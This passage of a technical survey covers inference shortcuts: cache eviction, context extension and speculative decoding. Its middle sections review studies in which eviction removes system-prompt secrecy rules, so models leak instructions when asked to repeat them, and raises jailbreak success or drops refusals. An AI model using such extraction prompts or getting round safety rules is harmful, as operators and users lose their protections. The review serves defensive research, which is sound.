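The theorem about attention is still valid, but it assumes SETH, which is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think attention is hard. The link between attention and the closest-pair problem still holds, because that part of the proof doesn't use SETH. Haverbeck and colleagues relied on SETH when they used a 2018 theorem by Rubinstein to show that the closest-pair problem is hard. The new k-SAT algorithms don't make that problem easy, because Rubinstein's theorem shows that a fast closest-pair algorithm would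 give a faster k-SAT algorithm, not the reverse.

A related conjecture might replace SETH. The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to find one vector from each of two lists of n vectors such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that this takes close to n² steps. It was still open in November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), which also proves a version without any assumption, but only for a restricted kind of circuit and longer vectors. *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) notes that most hardness results based on SETH start from Orthogonal Vectors. If Rubinstein's theorem can start there too, the result about attention holds under the weaker conjecture.

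*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to an older, surviving hypothesis, which rules out running times of 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ for 3-SAT. The argument based on SETH would turn a fast attention algorithm into a k-SAT algorithm far slower than that, so a fast attention algorithm wouldn't contradict the older hypothesis.

None of this makes sparse attention faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The hardness theorem also had little direct relevance to serving engines, because it concerns very large n and specially constructed inputs.

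Those inputs show how vAttention's guarantee could fail, because a single key in them can outweigh all the others. In its AIME test, vAttention used 2.5% of the remaining tokens to estimate how large its sample should be. If the selector missed the crucial key, that preliminary sample would also miss it about 97.5% of the time. The remaining tokens would then look alike, so vAttention would use a small sample and return a badly wrong output without detecting the error.

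## Do system prompts and refusals survive when cached tokens are discarded?

Models are restricted both by training, which teaches them to refuse certain requests, and by rules the operator can add in a system prompt, the text placed before every conversation. Cache eviction can delete a written rule, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Most of the evidence fits that difference. Some written rules stop working at moderate compression, while trained refusals have held up better, at least when the user's request stays in the cache.

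In an early example, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024, *No Token Left Behind*) used H2O to delete half the cache of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The safety instructions in the system prompt stopped working, and the model gave a harmful reply. One example can't show how often this happens. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) found that heavy compression can lower scores on safety benchmarks more than on other tests, and suggested the loss of safety wording in system prompts as a plausible cause.

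### Why some instructions fail first

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) studied the problem systematically in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. They tested the eviction methods StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. TOVA keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the prompt. K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, since these tokens tend to attract attention. The compression ratio is the share of cache entries deleted, so a ratio of 0.7 leaves 30% of the cache.

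The first experiment used 541 prompts based on the IFEval instruction-following test. With StreamingLLM, different types of instructions failed at different rates. For instance, Llama almost always replied in the requested language at low ratios, but this ability declined quickly when the prompt contained several instructions.

Some instructions are harder to follow from a compressed cache. Chen, Geh and colleagues ranked the instruction types by accuracy before and after compression. The ranking changed sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one, so difficulty can't be the only reason some instructions lose more accuracy than others. The other reason is what they call eviction bias, where a method deletes more of one instruction than of another.

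### Leaking the system prompt

In the paper's main case study, the model received a system prompt with two parts. The "defence" told it not to disclose its instructions and to answer any question about them with "I can't assist with that request." The "directive" was an ordinary IFEval instruction. In one test, a user made a normal request and a program checked whether the reply followed the directive. In the other, the user asked the model to repeat all its previous instructions. Only the system prompt was compressed, once and in advance.

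Chen, Geh and colleagues measured leaks with ROUGE-L recall:

recall = length of the longest word sequence shared in order ÷ number of words in the protected text

The shared words don't have to be adjacent. If the directive is "Answer in French and use no commas" and the model outputs "answer in French with no commas", five of the seven words match in order, giving a recall of 0.71. A paraphrase can reveal just as much and score far lower, so for Llama another model also graded how much of the meaning had leaked. Recall works less well for leaks of the defence itself, because a correct refusal repeats six of the defence's 56 words and so scores about 0.11 without leaking anything.

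With the defence placed first, both models usually kept following the directive even at high compression ratios. The directive rarely leaked at low ratios. Leakage rose sharply at intermediate ratios, where the cache still held the directive but had lost the instruction to keep it secret, and fell again at very high ratios, where the model had lost too much of the directive to repeat it.

StreamingLLM is the simplest example of how this happens. If a 50-token defence comes before a 50-token directive and the method has to delete half the cache, it keeps the first four tokens and the last 46, which is 8% of the defence and 92% of the directive.

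SnapKV and H2O also favoured the later instruction. SnapKV selects earlier tokens by the attention they receive from the last stretch of the prompt, which is part of the second instruction. H2O ranks tokens by the attention they receive, and tokens tend to attend to their neighbours, so the start of the prompt gets little attention from the end. Putting the defence last protected it better, but the models then stopped following the directive much sooner.

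TOVA kept more of the defence in either order, perhaps because the defence has a commanding tone. K-Norm deleted the two parts at nearly equal rates and still did badly on both tests, since equal rates don't help if the method deletes the words that carry the meaning.

### Protected words and fair eviction

Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which enlarges the cache. Whitelisting protects chosen tokens, in this case the 13 words from "do not disclose" to the end of the scripted refusal. Fair eviction makes the method keep the same share of each instruction:

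defence tokens kept ÷ defence tokens = directive tokens kept ÷ directive tokens

In the example above, the fair version of StreamingLLM keeps 26 tokens of the defence and 24 of the directive. For methods that rank tokens by attention, the fair version also counts only attention from within the same instruction.

The table shows the average improvement at ratios from 0.4 to 0.7. Each figure is half the gain in directive accuracy plus half the fall in leakage, so 0.22 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 and accuracy stayed the same.

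| Method | Whitelist, Llama 3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 | Fair, Llama 3 | Fair, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Both remedies helped StreamingLLM a great deal. Many of the other gains are small, and some are smaller than their reported spread, such as 0.006 ± 0.013 for fair H2O on Llama. The whitelist protects the exact sentence that the leakage test depends on, so its gains are good evidence that the eviction methods were deleting the wrong words. But an operator with a long system prompt would have to guess which sentences need protection.

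Fair eviction doesn't require such a guess, but the software has to know where each instruction begins and ends. It also treats all instructions as equally important, although an operator may care more about a safety rule than a formatting preference.

A further test used system prompts with 1,000 to 4,000 words of classification examples. The pattern was similar for prompts of up to 2,000 words. Between 3,000 and 4,000 words, the models leaked the prompt even with a full cache, so the test could show little about eviction at those lengths.

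### Refusals that come from training

Losing a safety instruction matters less if the model would refuse without it. In the study of soft refusals by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, each prompt consisted of safety instructions, 2,048 tokens of neutral filler and a harmful request. Eviction kept the first four tokens and the last 30%, which removed nearly all of the safety instructions but left the request.

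Qwen2.5-3B used fewer stock refusal phrases after eviction, but a classifier still counted 99.5% of its replies as refusals. Without the system prompt, the classifier counted 99.5% as refusals with the full cache and 97.5% after eviction. The refusals evidently came from training, and the safety instructions had little effect.

Eviction did lower the refusal rate on a different set of harmful requests, from the official HarmBench collection. The rate, as judged by the classifier, fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, a net loss of nine refusals in 200. SnapKV was tested only on the original requests and caused no loss of refusals by either measure.

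The gap between scoring methods was widest for Llama-3.2-3B, run with 4-bit weights. The share of replies containing stock refusal phrases fell from 96% to 39%, while the share the classifier passed stayed at 100%. The classifier detects harmful help, so it would also pass an irrelevant or garbled reply. People checked 56 disputed replies in the whole study, and this configuration alone produced about 122, so it isn't clear how many of its disputed replies were proper refusals.

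### AnchorKV

Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, report a much larger loss of refusals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, a compression method that processes every token up to a chosen layer and passes only a selected fraction, 25% in this test, to later layers. The harmful requests included text from an automated attack designed to make the model comply.

Compression raised the attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself generated the attack text, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when a different model generated it. These rates are averages over ten random seeds, and in the second case the results of the compressed and uncompressed runs barely overlapped.

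Ni and Lao suggest that the attack text attracts so much attention that the harmful words rank low and are dropped, leaving later layers with too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. This may be right, but they counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase. On the smaller Llama model above, the refusal rate measured this way fell by 57 points with no sign that the model gave more harmful help. Some of the rise in attack success could therefore come from refusals worded differently or replies that didn't address the request.

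Their remedy changes which tokens FastKV keeps. It starts with 312 harmful requests and harmless counterparts in similar wording, such as a request to exploit software flaws and a request to find and patch them. Averaging the keys at layer 15 for each group and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, the anchor. On new prompts from the same dataset, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. During compression each token then gets:

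score = attention score − λ × average attention score × harm score

The harm score measures how much the alignment between the token's key vector and the anchor exceeds a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, the method is identical to FastKV.

| Configuration | Attack success | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 30% (ten-seed average) | 49.2 |
| FastKV (λ = 0) | 68% | 47.6 |
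| λ = 0.3 | 34% | 47.6 |
| λ = 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| λ = 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| λ = 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| λ = 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

At λ = 10, the attack succeeded less than half as often as with the full cache. The LongBench average was about one point lower than with FastKV and 2.7 points lower than with the full cache. AnchorKV therefore makes the model refuse more than the reference configuration does, by the phrase count, instead of restoring the reference behaviour. The evaluation did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The runs with different penalties used a single seed and the same dataset that supplied the anchor.

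It is also unclear why the penalty works. It makes harmful-looking tokens *more* likely to be dropped, but if the model complies because those tokens are missing, dropping more of them should increase compliance. The model may fall back on a generic refusal once too little of the request is left, which Ni and Lao describe elsewhere as a fault of heavy compression. A phrase count would record such a reply as a success for AnchorKV.

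In its published settings, AnchorKV exempts the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores from the penalty, to protect the main content of the prompt. But a 25% budget keeps fewer tokens than that, so every token FastKV would keep is exempt and the penalty can't change the selection. The reported improvements must come from a smaller exemption or a larger budget, which makes it hard to tie them to a particular compression ratio.

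### When eviction should raise or lower refusals

RobustKV, a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues, uses cache eviction to defend against jailbreaks. As Ni and Lao describe it, a jailbreak prompt surrounds a harmful request with text that disguises it, and this works only if the text draws attention away from the request. The request's tokens therefore tend to rank lowest by attention. RobustKV evicts roughly the lowest-ranked 20% of tokens in every head, which removes most of the request but leaves the disguise. An attacker can try to make the request more prominent, but that weakens the disguise.

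This seems to contradict Ni and Lao's finding that dropping low-attention tokens helps attackers. The two results are compatible if refusing and giving harmful help are treated as separate outcomes:

harmful help = share of requests not refused × share of those replies that give usable help

Suppose a model with a full cache refuses 70 of 100 disguised harmful requests and gives usable help on the other 30. After eviction, it refuses only 40, but it has lost so much of the requests that it gives usable help on only 12 of the other 60. The rate of usable help has fallen from 30% to 12%, even though the share of replies without a refusal has doubled from 30% to 60%.

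What matters is which part of the prompt the method deletes. These are the effects one would expect, and no single study has compared them:

| Mainly deleted | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| A written rule that the refusal depends on | Fewer refusals |
| Words that reveal a harmful purpose, but not the details needed to answer | Fewer refusals and more harmful help |
| The request, with its disguise left in place | Less harmful help, with either a refusal or an irrelevant reply |
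| The disguise, with the request left in place | More refusals |

The amount deleted matters too. RobustKV deletes a fifth of the tokens, which may remove nearly all of a short request. FastKV, when set to keep 25% of tokens in the later layers, could easily lose the signs of harm while keeping enough of the request for the model to answer it. Ni and Lao also cite the RobustKV paper's finding that SnapKV, at typical compression rates, barely changed the success of two other kinds of attack. An operator can't infer the direction of the effect from the compression ratio alone.

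### A privacy refusal that disappeared

Kim, Kim and colleagues (*KVzip*, 2025) found a case in which the model no longer refused while they were testing a method meant to preserve a document's content for any later question. KVzip has the model repeat the document and keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention during the repetition. On most tasks, it could delete about 70% of the cache with little loss of accuracy.

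In one example, the text included a person's phone number and the user asked for it. Llama-3.1-8B with a full cache replied that it could not provide personal contact information, but with 40% of the cache it gave the number.

KVzip leaves the system prompt intact, so a deleted safety rule can't explain the change. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method keeps the information needed to reproduce the text and discards other information, including some that the refusal depended on. They also doubt that the practical risk is large, since a user who can query a cached document usually has permission to use it. For such a user, the compressed model arguably gave the better answer. This is a single example, but as in the system prompt leaks, compression removed the behaviour that protected private content without removing the content itself.

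### Sparse attention with a full cache

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no refusal test of sparse attention that keeps the full cache. The nearest match, *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2026), concerns misleading documents planted in the context. In its eviction tests, compression made the planted text less effective. One method reduced the rate at which this text corrupted answers by 13 to 16 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, but by only about one point in Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping tokens can evidently protect a model when the skipped text is harmful, but this doesn't show what happens when the skipped text is a safety rule.

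Eviction results do not carry over directly to sparse attention, because sparse attention does not always skip the same tokens. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) points out that hiding a fixed set of keys in a single pass through the model is mathematically equivalent to evicting them. But in a serving engine the selection changes with every new token, and often between layers and heads, so a rule skipped at one step can still influence the next.

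That second chance may come too late for a model without a reasoning stage, which often starts a refusal in its first few words. If the engine skips the rule at that point, the reply may have begun to comply before the engine selects it. A reasoning model has more opportunities to attend to the rule before it answers, but the engine still has to select it, and a rule such as "do not reveal these instructions" may not score highly while the model is generating reasoning about something else.

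Accuracy can fall even when the cache keeps every token, if attention uses only some of them. Yang, Kim and colleagues simulated an ideal selector by computing attention over the full cache and then using only the highest-scoring tokens. As the selection shrank, the model became less accurate at finding one line in a long list. With H2O keeping 20% of the cache, the model found the right line only 4.0% of the time. When the tokens H2O would have deleted were instead stored at 4 bits and all remained available to attention, accuracy was 100%, but the cache took up 41% of its original size instead of 20%. The researchers didn't repeat their safety example with either method, so it remains unknown whether a rule stored at 4 bits would have stopped the harmful reply.

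## What does stretching the context window at serving time change?

Context extension lets a model handle prompts longer than any it was trained on, whereas quantization and sparse attention reduce the memory or compute needed for prompts it can already handle. The engine changes how RoPE encodes position, usually through a few lines of configuration, so that the same weights accept perhaps two to four times as much text. In most engines the change applies to every request, so it alters the next-token distribution even for a 200-token question.

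### How RoPE encodes position

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point through an angle equal to the token's position times the pair's frequency. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the frequency as:

θᵢ = b^(−2i/D)

Here D is the number of channels in the head and i numbers the pairs from 0. The base b was 10,000 in early models and is often much larger now. When attention compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the two rotations partly cancel, so their positions affect the score only through the difference (m − n)θᵢ, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

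With 128 channels and a base of 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns about 57° per token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens. Meta trained the original LLaMA on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns less than 14°. At a distance of 8,000 tokens it turns 53°, an angle it never reached in training. The fast pairs completed the full circle many times during training, so longer distances produce no new angles for them.

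### Why attention fails beyond the trained length

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the unseen angles harm the model. In the Llama, Gemma and Olmo models it studied, a head's keys cluster in one direction and its queries in roughly the opposite one, so most attention scores are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is near zero, higher than nearly all the others. The first token therefore receives most of the attention when no other token is relevant, which is why window-based eviction keeps the first tokens.

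Past the trained length, the rotations spread the two clusters until they overlap. Irrelevant tokens then get positive scores, and in Llama 3 the first token's share of attention falls towards zero. The head mixes in information it would normally exclude.

The failure beyond the training length is abrupt. Wertheimer and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 4,000-token texts. With ordinary RoPE, its RULER score fell from 39.7% at 4,000 tokens to 0.01% at 8,000.

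### Position interpolation

Position interpolation squeezes the longer text into the range of positions the model knows. The scale factor s is the new maximum length divided by the trained length, and the engine divides every position by it:

m′ = m / s

With s = 4, a model trained on 2,048 tokens can take 8,192. Position 8,000 becomes 2,000, so no angle falls outside the trained range. But a distance of 1 becomes 0.25, so the fastest pair turns only 14° between neighbouring tokens instead of 57°. The model relies on the fast pairs to tell the order of nearby words, and interpolation slows all of them.

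### NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

NTK-aware scaling takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggests that networks struggle without fast-varying inputs. It leaves positions alone and raises the base:

b′ = b × s^(D/(D−2))

For s = 4 and 128 channels, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest pair keeps its speed, a pair in the middle turns at about half its old speed, and the slowest turns at exactly a quarter. Some pairs that were too slow to complete a circle in training slow down by less than a factor of 4, so they reach angles not seen in training towards the end of the extended window. Operators therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want and find the right value by trial.

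YaRN avoids this by sorting the pairs according to r, the number of full turns each makes over the trained length L:

- turns: r = Lθ / 2π
- blend: γ = 0 if r < 1, γ = 1 if r > 32, and γ = (r − 1)/31 in between
- new frequency: θ′ = (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ

Peng and colleagues found that the thresholds of 1 and 32 work for Llama models. In the LLaMA example, the 17 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 23 slowest get the full interpolation, and the other 24 get a mixture of the two. Nearby tokens stay as distinct as before, and the slow pairs stay within the range of angles used in training.

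YaRN also multiplies every query and every key by the same number:

0.1 ln(s) + 1

For s = 4, the factor is 1.139. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the scores grow by a factor of 1.139², or about 1.30, which makes attention sharper. If a head attends to two tokens and one scores 2 points higher, that token's share of the weight rises from 88% to 93%. A longer context contains more irrelevant tokens, each taking a little weight, and the sharpening offsets some of that loss. The formula is purely empirical. Peng and colleagues fitted it to the settings that gave four LLaMA models the lowest perplexity.

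### Scaling in training and scaling by configuration

Some developers train their models with scaled positions. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, note that the Olmo 3 models were trained with YaRN at a factor of 8, which gives them a native window of about 64,000 tokens. YaRN is part of the reference configuration for those models, so removing it would be a change from that configuration. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were trained without YaRN, so an operator who switches it on runs their weights with angles and attention scores that they were not trained with.

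It also matters whether the factor is fixed. Static scaling uses the same s for every request. Dynamic scaling recalculates it at each step:

s = max(1, current length / trained length)

A 200-token prompt then has s = 1 and gets exactly the reference distribution. Peng and colleagues point out that once the text passes the trained length, s grows with every token, so all the earlier keys need new rotations. The engine therefore has to store keys unrotated and rotate them at each step. The result still differs slightly from running the whole text from scratch, because the cached keys in deeper layers come from attention that the model computed with a smaller s.

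How much static scaling alters a short prompt depends on the trained length. The formulas above give the largest change in any pair's angle over a distance of 200 tokens, with s = 4 and the Llama thresholds:

| Trained length | Example | Largest change in angle | Scores multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | LLaMA | about 218° | 1.30 |
| 32,768 | Qwen2.5 | about 14° | 1.30 |
| 262,144 | Qwen3.8 | about 1.7° | 1.30 |

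For a current model with a long native window, stretching the window barely changes the rotations in a short prompt. The sharpening still applies at full strength, so it probably accounts for most of the effect on such a prompt. Results from older models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones.

### Qwen's guidance on short texts

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 with a native window of 262,144 tokens. The model card includes a configuration that extends the window to 1,000,000 tokens using YaRN with a factor of 4. Qwen warns that all the notable open-source engines implement YaRN statically, applying the same factor regardless of input length, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". It advises operators to change the setting only when they need long contexts, and to use a smaller factor when that is enough, such as 2 for texts of about 524,000 tokens.

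On the same card, however, Qwen suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning and 131,072 tokens of final response for agent tasks. Together these exceed the native window even before counting the prompt. An operator who follows this advice on a single server has to leave YaRN on for every request, including short ones.

The card doesn't give a length at which Qwen validated the model with YaRN. Several of its coding benchmarks used a 256K context window, which fits inside the native one, so those scores don't measure the extended configuration. In its *vLLM* guide for Qwen3, an earlier generation, Qwen says it validated YaRN's performance and advises against enabling YaRN when the average context is no longer than 32,768 tokens. The validated length was 131,072 tokens, four times the length used in pretraining.

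Two vLLM recipes, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* and *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, advise leaving static YaRN off unless the server handles long prompts. vLLM's general documentation page, *Context Extension*, doesn't include this warning, so an operator who reads only that page won't see it. The page's example starts a small Qwen3 model with a factor of 4 and then sends it a short prompt, "Hello".

An operator can serve both short and long requests well by running two sets of servers and sending only long requests to those with the extended context window. This depends on correct routing, and Anthropic once sent short requests to its long-context servers by mistake.

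Qwen3.8's design may limit the harm. Only 16 of the 27B model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in those layers RoPE rotates just 64 of the 256 channels in each head. Peng and colleagues build the sharpening factor into the rotation itself, and an engine that does the same would multiply only the rotated channels' part of each attention score by 1.30. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how this affects short prompts.

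### Measured effects on early models

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on the original LLaMA 7B, without further training. The table shows perplexity on ten long mathematical documents with a factor of 4. Perplexity normally falls as the model sees more context, so each column is best read from top to bottom.

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 4.05 | – | – |
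| Position interpolation | 7.09 | 6.39 | 6.18 |
| NTK-aware | 4.27 | 3.84 | over 10 |
| YaRN without the attention factor | 4.39 | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| YaRN, static | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.65 |
| YaRN, dynamic | 4.05 | 3.67 | 3.65 |

Within the trained length, interpolation seriously degraded the model, and static YaRN raised perplexity by about 3%. Dynamic YaRN caused no loss there and matched the static version at the full 8,192 tokens. The attention factor helped even at 2,048 tokens, which suggests it partly compensates for the altered rotations. A newer model has little alteration to compensate for in a short prompt, so the factor could do more harm than good there.

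Performance on short texts worsens as the scaling factor grows. At 2,048 tokens, static YaRN's perplexity was 4.07 with a factor of 2 and 4.61 with a factor of 16. This supports Qwen's advice to choose the smallest factor that covers the length of the texts.

Models still lost some accuracy after further training with the scaled positions. After 400 training steps at a factor of 16, LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 35.7% to 30.0%. Llama 2 lost less, dropping 1.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 3.0 at 13 billion. Some of these losses may have occurred because the further training used only books.

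### Results from 2026 on untrained YaRN

Mehta and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with and without YaRN on MRCR, a conversation-retrieval test also used in vLLM's cache studies. The model's native window is about 32,000 tokens.

| Context length | Without YaRN | With YaRN | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 38.9 | 34.6 | 26 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 36.5 | 30.2 | 30 |
| 16,000–32,000 | 46.5 | 31.9 | 30 |
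| 32,000–64,000 | 16.5 | 24.2 | 30 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 31 |

These results are consistent with Qwen's warning. Inside the native window, YaRN lowered the average score from about 41 to 32. Beyond it, YaRN raised the average from about 11 to 18, which is still a poor score. Mehta and colleagues report one average for everything above 8,000 tokens, in which the losses and gains nearly cancel (26.3 without YaRN and 24.4 with it). An operator who saw only that average would conclude that enabling YaRN hardly matters.

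Each row has only about 30 examples, so the individual differences are uncertain. Two other tests in the paper show no clear pattern. On BABILong, where the model must combine three facts scattered through a book, YaRN lowered the score by 2.7 points at 1,000 tokens, raised it by 2.7 at 4,000 and lowered it by 5.9 at 32,000. With roughly 300 questions at each length and scores near 20%, chance alone could produce most of these differences. On LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, the model with YaRN answered two more questions correctly between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and one fewer between 64,000 and 128,000.

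Wertheimer and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance on short texts and a much larger improvement on long ones. Their models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, had no further training for long inputs.

| RULER score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1B, YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 |
| 3B, ordinary RoPE | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3B, YaRN | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

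On three common-sense tests with short prompts, YaRN lowered the average score by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. The long-text results are close to a best case, because the tests supplied YaRN with each input's final length in advance. A server with a fixed factor doesn't have this information, and a conversation's final length is unknown when it starts.

The benefit beyond the trained length is therefore large in simple retrieval and uncertain in harder tasks, and it shrinks as the context grows. In *Shuffle the Context* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model in the standard way and then used YaRN to extend it past its training window. The model scored 42.0 at 128,000 tokens and 23.9 at 256,000.

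Two papers that propose replacements for YaRN also describe its drawbacks. *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that scaling all heads alike lowers scores on short texts, and *MrRoPE* (2026) found that YaRN involves trade-offs across the extended window and isn't consistently the best method. Finding faults with YaRN helps the case for both replacements, but the results agree with the earlier evidence.

Training can close much of the gap. When Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 60 short MRCR examples with YaRN enabled, its score between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens rose from 11.4 to 44.1. Fine-tuning without YaRN reached 31.7, so much of the gain came from learning the task. Their method, which also assigns the short training texts positions drawn from a longer range, reached 68.8. An operator could truthfully advertise a 128,000-token version of this model after either training it further or only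 changing a configuration file, but users would get very different results.

### Refusals with scaled positions

Searches up to December 2026 found no test that compares refusal counts with position scaling on and off at the same prompt length. Several studies measure refusals on long prompts, but they vary only the prompt length, not the position encoding.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that involve using tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Its title calls the models' safety mechanisms unstable in long contexts. But in preliminary runs the agents' performance also declined markedly from about 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. An agent that performs this poorly may do less harm simply because it can't finish the task.

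*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spreads a harmful aim across fragments of a long text, so the model has to infer what the user wants. Two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training refused reliably when the harmful request was stated directly, but less reliably when they had to infer it. This kind of failure can come from the model's reasoning even when its position encoding works correctly.

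Models can also decline to answer more often as the context grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku declined 0% of questions with a false premise at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. The questions were harmless, and a correct reply would have pointed out the false premise. Someone using a safety test that counts only refusals might mistake this increase for greater caution.

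Such studies can show how a model behaves at a given length in the tested configuration. They can't isolate the effect of scaling, because a longer prompt also adds distracting text and often puts more distance between the safety instructions and the reply. They also don't cover short requests on a server with YaRN switched on, which is the case Qwen warns about.

We can't tell from the mechanism which direction any effect will take. Sharper attention could strengthen a safety rule that already has a high attention score and weaken one with a low score. A model that refuses by a narrow margin could shift toward refusing or complying, as Mistral-7B did under cache quantization.

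A direct test would send the same short harmful and harmless requests to two servers, one with the native configuration and one with a scaling factor of 4, and count the refusals that change. A second native run at a different batch size would measure the noise floor. The same test works for prompts up to the trained length. Beyond that length, the unscaled model breaks down and can no longer serve as the baseline.

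## When does speculative decoding stop reproducing the target model?

Speculative decoding reproduces the target model's output distribution when it uses the strict acceptance rule. Relaxed rules accept some draft tokens that the strict rule would reject, which shifts the output towards the draft model's distribution. Simple formulas give the size of this shift at each step, so relaxed decoding is easier to analyse than KV-cache quantization or attention that skips tokens.

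### Drafting and checking

The draft model can be a separate small model, a few extra layers attached to the target, or a lookup that finds a matching phrase earlier in the text. If it proposes three tokens, the target model processes all three in one run. This takes little longer than producing a single token because the GPU spends most of its time reading the weights and the cache from memory. The run gives the target's next-token distribution at each of the three positions and at the position after them.

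The engine checks the drafts from left to right and keeps each one that passes. At the first failure it draws a replacement and discards the remaining drafts, because the draft model generated them to follow the rejected token. If all three pass, the engine also draws a fourth token from the target's distribution. vLLM calls the drafts that pass accepted tokens, the replacement a recovered token and the fourth token a bonus token. Each run of the target produces between one and four tokens.

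### Why strict acceptance is exact

Let p be the target's distribution at one position and q the draft model's. Strict acceptance works as follows:

- keep a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x))
- after a rejection, draw the replacement from (p − q)₊ / Σ(p − q)₊

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so replacements come only from tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.

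For example, the reply to one borderline request can start with "Sorry" (a refusal), "Could" (a question to the user) or "Sure" (an answer).

| | "Sorry" | "Could" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Draft, q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The engine always keeps "Sorry" and "Could", and keeps "Sure" with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40% of the time. It therefore accepts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of drafts. The other 30% are rejected "Sure" tokens, which the engine always replaces with "Sorry", the only token with a lower probability under the draft model than under the target model. The final probability of "Sorry" is 0.2 from accepted drafts plus 0.3 from replacements, or 0.5, which matches the target model.

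The general proof has four steps:

1. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the probability that it proposes x and the engine keeps it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).
2. Summed over all tokens, this gives an acceptance probability of 1 − TV(p, q). The rejection probability is TV(p, q), which also equals Σ(p − q)₊.
3. The probability of a rejection followed by x as the replacement is TV × (p(x) − q(x))₊ / TV = (p(x) − q(x))₊.
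4. The two routes to x add up to min(p(x), q(x)) + (p(x) − q(x))₊ = p(x).

This holds at every position, whatever the preceding text, so the whole output also follows the target's distribution. The proof doesn't require q to resemble p, so a bad draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution.

The proof requires the engine's check to use the distribution that the draft token came from. Suppose the draft model always proposes its top token, "Sure", but the engine checks it as if the draft model had picked it with probability 0.5. The engine then outputs "Sorry" 60% of the time, "Sure" 40% of the time and "Could" never. The correct method sets q("Sure") to 1, which makes the output exact again, but the engine then accepts only 20% of drafts. SGLang's documentation describes this lower acceptance rate for one of its draft models, and offers a setting that draws the drafts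 at random and passes their true probabilities to the check.

The replacement step matters as much as the acceptance step. Wang, Kasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIVERSED* that the accepted tokens alone follow a distribution proportional to min(p, q). In the example, only 29% of accepted tokens are "Sorry", and the replacements raise its overall share to 50%. An engine that drew its replacements from p itself would produce "Sorry" only 35% of the time.

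vLLM tests both parts of its implementation. According to its documentation page *Speculative Decoding*, one test confirms that the sampler's output converges to the target distribution, and others confirm that greedy decoding gives the same text with and without drafts.

### The limit on acceptance

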